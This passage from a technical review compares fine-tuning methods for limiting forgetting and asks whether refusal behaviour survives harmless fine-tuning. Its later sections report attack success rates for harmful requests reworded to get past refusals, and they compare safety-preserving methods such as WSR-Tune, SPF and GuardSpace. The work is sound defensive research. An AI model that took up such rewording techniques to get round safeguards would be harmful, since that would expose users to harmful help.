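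Small batches help because they give the model more training steps for the same amount of data. At low learning rates each step is small, so the model may need the extra steps to learn the task, and Joshi and colleagues found that these steps did not cause additional forgetting. They also found that forgetting starts early in training at high rates, so running fewer passes over the data would not have prevented it.

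It is unclear how much of RPSFT's benefit a lower learning rate could achieve alone. The RPSFT paper already used a rate of one millionth, which is low for SFT, but it made 12 or 20 passes through the data, whereas Joshi and colleagues made two through theirs. A shorter run or an even lower rate might be the right comparison for RPSFT, but the paper tries neither.

A lower learning rate does not always preserve more of a model's existing abilities. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without prior instruction tuning, on worked reasoning at two learning rates. After one pass at the higher rate (5 × 10⁻⁵), its instruction-following score fell from 64.2 to 54.3. After one pass at the lower rate (10⁻⁵), it fell to 40.5, even though the model had learned less mathematics. A second pass at the lower rate brought mathematics most of the way up to the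 level of the higher-rate run but left instruction following at 41.6. Low-rate training may have left the model partway through a temporary dip, like the card-game model that broke the answer format at the start of SFT. Developers therefore have to measure retention even when they use a low rate.

Finding good settings need not require a full search. In the runs by Joshi and colleagues, a search that tried four settings instead of all 21 found equally good ones for chemistry and tool use, and slightly worse ones for the bar exam. Three of the nine retention tests were enough to pick the same settings as the full set. Four training runs are still far more work than the extra 6% that RPSFT adds to one. That advantage holds only if RPSFT works at its default settings, since a developer who has to tune k and λ also needs several runs.

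Joshi and colleagues used three measures of distance to track how far the weights moved from the original, and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. If distance does not separate good runs from bad ones, methods that limit it, such as an L2 anchor, are restraining the wrong quantity. The direction of the movement might still separate them. Joshi and colleagues did not measure rotation, but measuring it on their saved models would test the hypothesis without further training.

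### Mixing in old data

Replay adds examples of general tasks to the new training data. In the curvature picture, if these examples are weighted by β, they add βHΔ to the gradient, where Δ is the change in the model's weights and H is the curvature of the loss on old tasks. This term pulls the weights back strongly in directions where the old tasks are sensitive and weakly elsewhere, in every matrix of the model. Replay therefore acts on the curvature directly, while RPSFT has to approximate the sensitive directions from the SVD.

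According to *Finetune Once* (2025), fine-tuning on a mixture of general and specialised data balances performance on the two better than ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA does. The drawback is that the right mixture differs between fields and has to be searched for. Trying one, two, three, four and five parts general data to one part specialised data means processing 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20 times as much data as the specialised dataset contains.

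Replay also protects only the abilities that the old data cover. When the old data are unavailable, the model can generate a substitute. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* cites a study in which rehearsing on the model's own generated text reduced forgetting across a sequence of tasks. The same paper tested model merging, which combines the weights of several versions of a model, and found that it did not reliably help.

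The RPSFT paper includes no replay baseline, although a developer who has a batch of OOD data for choosing k could add similar data to the training mixture instead.

### Training on the model's own answers

RL changes which answers the model learns from. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that RL causes less forgetting because it favours solutions close to what the model already does. The paper measures closeness by the KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ) between the original and fine-tuned models' answers on the new task.

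In a small experiment that illustrates the argument, a network sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity (even or odd). Suppose that for a picture of a 4 it gives most of its probability to "4", some to "2", almost none to "8" and the rest to odd digits. RL rewards "4" and "2" alike, so the network can succeed by moving probability from the odd digits to the even digits it already favors. SFT with the label "8", which is also correct, forces it to move probability to "8" from all the other digits, including "4" and "2".

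In this setting, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whichever method had trained the network. Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels would change the network's behaviour least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. The choice of labels therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm. In language models, KL divergence explained less of the variation (71%), and *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. But it also found that SFT caused less forgetting when its training answers came from a model that had already been trained with RL.

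Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the size, sparsity and rank of the weight changes, but none predicted forgetting consistently. Like the distance measurements by Joshi and colleagues, this suggests that changes in the model's answers predict forgetting better than the amount of change in its weights. Neither group tested the angles of the leading subspaces.

The results with language models strongly favoured RL. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, with different settings, and compared the best trade-offs that SFT and RL could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, models trained with RL kept their earlier abilities almost unchanged, while those trained with SFT lost them. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a model that also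 handles images. Training on a sequence of tasks with SFT cut its MMLU-Pro score from 47.5% to 30.6%. Training on all the tasks at once still cut it by 14.3 points, so training in sequence was not the main problem. RL with GRPO raised its score on a test of questions about images from 52.1% to 54.2%.

These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Joshi and colleagues, who used two of the same tasks and found SFT settings that caused little forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues may not have tried the best combinations of learning rate and batch size for SFT, or the smaller model may forget more easily. Running both sets of settings on both models would resolve the conflict.

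Unlike SFT, RL needs a rule for scoring answers. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) also trains on the model's own answers, but it learns from reference answers instead of a scoring rule. The model answers a training question, and a second copy of the model, which is also given the reference answer, computes probabilities for each next token in the model's answer. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's.

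Joshi and colleagues tuned the settings of both SDFT and SFT before comparing them. For each new task, the table shows the largest gain, in percentage points, among settings that lost no more than 2 or 3 points of earlier ability on the data used for tuning.

| New task | SFT, loss up to 2 | SDFT, loss up to 2 | SFT, loss up to 3 | SDFT, loss up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
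| Tool use | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | 7.3 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 18.5 |

With tuning, SFT does about as well as SDFT on chemistry and tool use, so most of the apparent advantage of training on the model's own answers disappears. On the bar exam, SFT could gain 23.3 points only by losing 9.9 points elsewhere, and when losses elsewhere were limited to 3 points, it gained less than half as much as SDFT. Methods such as RPSFT have the most potential on tasks like this one, where a better learning rate does not remove the conflict between learning and retention, but nobody has published a test of RPSFT on the bar exam.

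Another option is to penalise changes in the model's answers directly. Anchored supervised fine-tuning, which *PriFT* describes, adds a KL penalty to DFT to keep the model near its pretrained version. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) uses an anchor that moves during training. On 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models, this method gave large gains on three tasks and kept general performance close to that of the untuned model. Plain SFT gained the most on those tasks but lost much more general performance.

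### A comparison that would decide the matter

A fair test would tune every method separately and compare OOD accuracy at the same ID accuracy. For plain SFT, this means trying several learning rates, batch sizes and stopping points. RPSFT would need the same search plus k and λ, and the L2 anchor would have its own λ. LoRA, DFT, replay and SDFT would each get a suitable learning rate. Every method should get the same number of runs, because the best of 40 will usually look better than the best of 20 even if the methods are equally good.

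The experimenters would plot each run by its ID and OOD accuracy and draw a line through each method's best trade-offs. If RPSFT's line lay above that of plain SFT, its penalty would achieve a better trade-off than gentler training does. If it also lay above the lines for the L2 anchor and for a penalty on an equally large block of random directions, the improvement would come from protecting the leading singular directions in particular.

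The test would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If exactly one of two models is right on 20% of n questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(0.2/n). That is 5.3 percentage points for the 70 MMLU-Pro questions in the RPSFT paper and 0.4 for the full benchmark of about 12,000.

More test questions would not remove the variation between training runs. In Joshi and colleagues' tuned runs, the loss of earlier abilities on chemistry and the bar exam had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.7 points across three random seeds. Before any RL, RPSFT's OOD gains over plain SFT are 0.1 to 1.6 points, so single runs cannot establish them.

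A model's average score can also stay level while it forgets some facts and learns others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* counts the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, then subtracts the number expected from guessing. On a four-option test with 70% accuracy before and after, guessing would turn about 3% of the answers from right to wrong. Reporting this count at equal ID accuracy would show whether RPSFT preserves what the model knew or offsets lost knowledge with gains elsewhere.

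## Whether safety behaviour survives fine-tuning better

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can lose some of that behaviour when a developer fine-tunes it on harmless data, such as mathematics problems. This is a question of OOD robustness because the fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests. The training loss therefore doesn't depend on whether the model would refuse one, and it doesn't penalise weight changes that weaken refusals.

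The form of the fine-tuning data may also weaken refusals. Every prompt in a typical training set gets an answer, so a model can fit the data partly by becoming more likely to answer any prompt. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that refusal training can act mainly on the first few tokens of a response. If so, training a model to open every response with a worked solution could weaken its refusals even if none of the data concerns safety.

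The choice of harmless fine-tuning data makes a large difference to how often a model refuses harmful requests. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on four tasks, then gave it harmful requests, some plain and some reworded to get past refusals. On average, the model failed to refuse 7.8% of them after training on medical questions, 14.5% after learning to sort news stories by topic, and about 21% after training on either science questions or school mathematics.

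### RPSFT's safety scores

One of the six benchmarks in RPSFT's OOD average measures safety. The table shows mean scores over four answers per question and includes the token-reweighting method DFT for comparison.

| Model | Before training | Plain SFT | RPSFT | DFT | SFT then RL | RPSFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.43 | 57.83 | 60.55 | 60.45 | 58.85 | 59.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.00 | 70.30 | 70.45 | 72.35 | 71.90 | 71.93 |
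| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.90 | 59.98 | 60.83 | 66.03 | 63.63 | 63.15 |

RPSFT prevented only 6% of the safety loss in the larger Qwen model and 14% in the smaller one. With about 1,000 questions, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of up to about 1.1 points from random sampling of answers. Both Qwen gains are smaller than that. Llama's gain of 2.7 points is harder to attribute to sampling, but it comes from a single pair of training runs. DFT kept nearly all of the Qwen models' safety scores, but they did worse in mathematics.

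It is unclear what the scores measure. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* calls the test "Safety Benchmark" and gives no source, sample question or scoring rule. A lower score could mean that a model refuses fewer harmful requests, refuses more harmless ones, or answers questions about safety less accurately.

The smaller Qwen model also became less consistent. Plain SFT lowered its mean score but raised its Pass@4 from 69.1 to 80.2. Together, these scores imply that all four answers were correct at least 56% of the time before training and at most 53% after SFT. For safety, how often all four are correct matters more than Pass@4, because a user who gets a refusal can ask again.

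After RL, RPSFT's advantage over plain SFT nearly disappeared, with the two differing by less than half a point on every model. RL recovered about 60% of the loss that plain SFT had caused in each Qwen model, even though both RL and SFT used only mathematics problems.

One possible reason for the weak results on Qwen is that RPSFT protects the wrong part of the weights. Zhu and colleagues found that RL barely rotates the leading singular directions, even in Llama models tuned on human preferences. Preference tuning is one way developers teach models to refuse requests. If safety training mostly changes the minor directions, penalising changes to the leading ones would do little to preserve safety behaviour.

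In that case, protecting more directions should help, but the results for the larger Qwen model do not show this. With one answer per question, its safety score was 74.5 before training, 70.1 after plain SFT, 71.1 at RPSFT's default rank and 70.1 at full rank. At full rank, its scores on the other five OOD benchmarks were all within two points of the untuned model's.

Luck may explain part of that gap, since the untuned model scored only 73.0 when it answered each question four times. The paper's sample code also leaves most coordinates of the feed-forward matrices free to change even at full rank, so changes there could have affected safety. Llama's one-answer safety score was 63.4 at rank 256, 68.7 at rank 512 and 61.7 at rank 768. With no clear pattern, the sweep does not show which rank is best for safety.

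### Finding protected directions from safety data

RPSFT chooses its directions from the original weights alone, while Kim and colleagues' WSR-Tune uses harmful requests paired with refusals. WSR-Tune runs these examples through a safety-trained model and records the input vectors to each weight matrix W. If H is the matrix with these vectors as its columns, an SVD of HHᵀ gives perpendicular input directions, ordered by how large the inputs are along each one.

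The method then uses these directions as the columns of a matrix U and writes the weights W in new coordinates as WU. It measures how sensitive the loss on the refusals is to each entry of WU, freezes the most sensitive 10% of entries in each matrix, and trains the rest on the new task.

For example, suppose one row of W is (6, 8) and the safety examples mostly use the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the row's coefficient for that direction is frozen, training can still change both weights, for instance to (5.2, 8.6). The response to the safety examples stays the same because both versions of the row give an output of 10 for the input (0.6, 0.8).

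Kim and colleagues tested the method with harmful requests from a public collection, both as written and after three kinds of automated rewording. They counted an attack as successful if the response did not begin with a standard refusal phrase. The table gives the average attack success rate over the four versions, along with accuracy on the mathematics task used for training.

| Model | Attack success, ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Attack success, WSR-Tune (%) | Task accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Task accuracy, WSR-Tune (%) |
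|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8 | 6.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0 | 1.4 | 45.9 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.7 | 6.4 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6 | 2.7 | 67.3 | 70.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4 | 5.0 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

WSR-Tune lowered attack success on every model and reduced task accuracy on only one. The reductions in attack success for Qwen and Gemma are less than a point and could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues give no attack success rates for the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear what share of the safety loss the method prevented.

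Nearly all the successful attacks used reworded requests. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B still refused every plain request, so a test that used only those would have missed the damage. The model failed to refuse 48.5% of requests with the most effective kind of rewording, and WSR-Tune reduced this to 18.0%.

A uniform weakening of refusals could produce this pattern. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of refusing by 3 on every harmful request. A refusal rate of 99.9% would then fall to 98%, while a rate of 95% would fall to 49%.

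Kim and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B with an AI judge in place of the list of refusal phrases, and attack success was 17.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 7.4% after WSR-Tune. Like the list, the judge checked only whether the model refused, so neither test measures how much harmful help the model gave when it didn't refuse. A model that refused many harmless requests could also do well on both tests.

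### Whether the new coordinates help

Much of WSR-Tune's benefit may come from freezing sensitive weights rather than from changing the coordinates. On Llama-2-7B, freezing the most sensitive weights in the original coordinates reduced attack success from 20.8% to 9.2%, and using the new coordinates reduced it further, to 6.9%.

That further gain of 2.3 points could largely be chance. In a variant of WSR-Tune, Kim and colleagues reordered the output coordinates and flipped some of their signs. This should not change which entries the method freezes or how the optimiser updates the others, but attack success was 8.4% instead of 6.9%. Mathematically equivalent runs can therefore differ by about 1.5 points. An earlier comparison on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B favours the new coordinates more clearly. With 10% of the parameters frozen in both cases, attack success was 34.0% in the original coordinates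 and 14.7% in the new ones.

Freezing 1% of the entries worked as well as freezing 10%, at 6.8%. Training in the new coordinates may therefore help even without freezing, because Adam-type optimisers scale each coordinate's step separately. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would test this, but Kim and colleagues don't report one.

They also adapted a method that protects whole output directions, chosen by how strongly the safety examples use them. This is closer to protecting singular directions. It did worse than freezing individual entries, with an attack success rate of 15.1% on Llama-2-7B. They did not test RPSFT.

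As in the wider research on forgetting, the comparison depends on the baseline. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary LoRA reached 25.3% task accuracy with 5.8% attack success, while WSR-Tune reached 13.7% with 5.6% attack success. The full fine-tuning runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 50 times RPSFT's and may have been too high for this model. LoRA does not always preserve safety, however, since it raised attack success on Llama-2-7B to 25.9%. Applying WSR-Tune to the LoRA adapters reduced that to 7.4% but also lowered task accuracy from 36.2% to 33.5%.

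Stronger constraints can preserve refusals, but with a much larger loss in task performance. AsFT penalises weight changes perpendicular to the difference between the weights of an aligned and an unaligned model. In Kim and colleagues' runs on Llama-2-7B, it lowered attack success to 5.3%, but the model solved only 19.7% of the school mathematics problems.

### Blocking only the harmful part of an update

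Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a more selective method called SPF in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. According to Kim and colleagues, SPF finds a small set of directions from the gradients of a safety loss. When the task gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, SPF removes the part of the task gradient that lies in those directions. Otherwise, it leaves the task gradient unchanged.

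For example, suppose the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the task gradient is (−3, 4). Their dot product is negative, so a small step that lowers the task loss by following the task gradient downhill would raise the safety loss. SPF would remove the first coordinate, leaving (0, 4), and a small step along that has no first-order effect on safety. If the task gradient were (3, 4), a small downhill step would lower both losses, so SPF would leave the gradient unchanged. RPSFT penalises any movement in its protected block, even movement that would help.

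GuardSpace, another method that Kim and colleagues describe, protects refusals in LoRA models. It starts the adapter from components with low sensitivity and keeps its updates in a null space, the set of directions that the recorded harmful prompts do not use. If P projects onto those directions and x is an input vector from one of those prompts, then Px = 0, so the projected adapter BAP adds nothing to the layer's output for that prompt. The projection also stops the adapter from drifting back into the directions those prompts use during training, which choosing only its starting point would not do.

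If every adapted layer met this condition exactly, the model would process the recorded prompts just as it did before fine-tuning. In practice, activations tend to spread at least weakly over many directions, so computing a useful null space requires ignoring the weak ones. New harmful prompts may also produce activations in directions that the recorded prompts did not.

Kim and colleagues did not test SPF or GuardSpace, but they tested SaLoRA, which also keeps the adapter's effects perpendicular to estimated safety features. Attacks succeeded more often with SaLoRA than with ordinary LoRA on four of six chat models, while the LoRA version of WSR-Tune lowered attack success on all six. SaLoRA was a rival method that they ran themselves, so better settings might have improved its results. Even so, projecting away from estimated safety features evidently does not guarantee safer behaviour.

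*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) constrains the model's hidden states instead of its weights. It keeps the "refusal direction", a direction in the hidden states associated with refusing, more stable during instruction tuning. The paper reports that this significantly reduces safety risks while the model keeps its gains on the new task. Stabilising one direction may not be enough, however, since Kim and colleagues cite a study that found a dominant direction for refusal and several perpendicular directions for other safety-related features.

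### The dispute over separate safety directions

Another study that Kim and colleagues cite found that safety-related directions overlap substantially with those used for general abilities, in both weights and activations, and that safety does not occupy a distinct linear subspace. If the same directions serve both purposes, these methods are less useful, because freezing those directions to protect refusals also limits what the model can learn from the new task.

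WSR-Tune's measurements show considerable overlap between safety and mathematics examples. Kim and colleagues ran new examples of both kinds through the model and measured how much of the squared size of the input vectors lay in the protected directions. In the new coordinates, the share was 53% for safety and 36% for mathematics, compared with 32% and 29% in the original coordinates. The new coordinates therefore separate the two better, but far from completely, and Kim and colleagues do not claim a complete separation.

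Some overlap is likely because of how the method chooses what to freeze. Each entry's gradient depends partly on how strongly the input uses the corresponding direction. If most text uses a direction strongly, the entries for that direction can score highly on safety examples even if they have no special role in refusals.

However, overlap alone does not show that protection must lower task accuracy. A model may learn the new task through other directions, which would explain why WSR-Tune rarely lowered task accuracy. The task and safety gradients can also point the same way along a shared direction, which then needs no protection. A more direct test than overlap would be to measure how often the gradients conflict during training and how much task accuracy falls when a method removes the conflict.

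Freezing the parts of a model identified as producing refusals does not guarantee that it will keep refusing. Kim and colleagues tested SN-Tune, which freezes neurons identified as important for safety. On Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded 54.4% of the time after SN-Tune, compared with 9.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The remaining weights may have learned to override the frozen neurons. But freezing neurons should not by itself make a model so much less safe than freezing nothing, so the runs may also have differed in their safety training or other settings.

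### Preserving a model's faults

A penalty that keeps weights near their starting values could preserve bad behaviour along with good, because RPSFT has no information about which behaviours are desirable. If a model already complies with certain harmful requests, or refuses harmless ones, the penalty could make those faults harder to correct during fine-tuning. This is an inference from how the method works, which the RPSFT experiments do not test.

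The choice of starting weights therefore matters. If a developer anchored an instruction-tuned model to its weights from before safety training, the penalty would tend to weaken its refusals.

Methods that use safety data could preserve faults too. A perfect null-space projection would keep the model's responses to the recorded harmful prompts unchanged, including any harmful responses. A developer could reduce this risk by recording only prompts that the model already handles well. SPF should be less prone to the problem because it allows updates that lower the safety loss.

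Protecting a model's leading directions during one round of fine-tuning need not slow later safety training. RPSFT does this with a penalty in the training loss, which a developer can remove before the next stage. Keeping the penalty could slow safety training if the model had to change those directions to become safer.

The RL results are only indirect evidence, because the RL stage included neither the penalty nor safety training. The smaller Qwen model's safety score rose by 3.7 points when RL followed plain SFT and by 2.3 when it followed RPSFT. For the larger Qwen model, the gains were 1.6 and 1.5 points. Llama's score rose by 1.0 after plain SFT and fell by 1.3 after RPSFT. A direct test would give models from both methods the same safety training and compare how quickly they learned to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.
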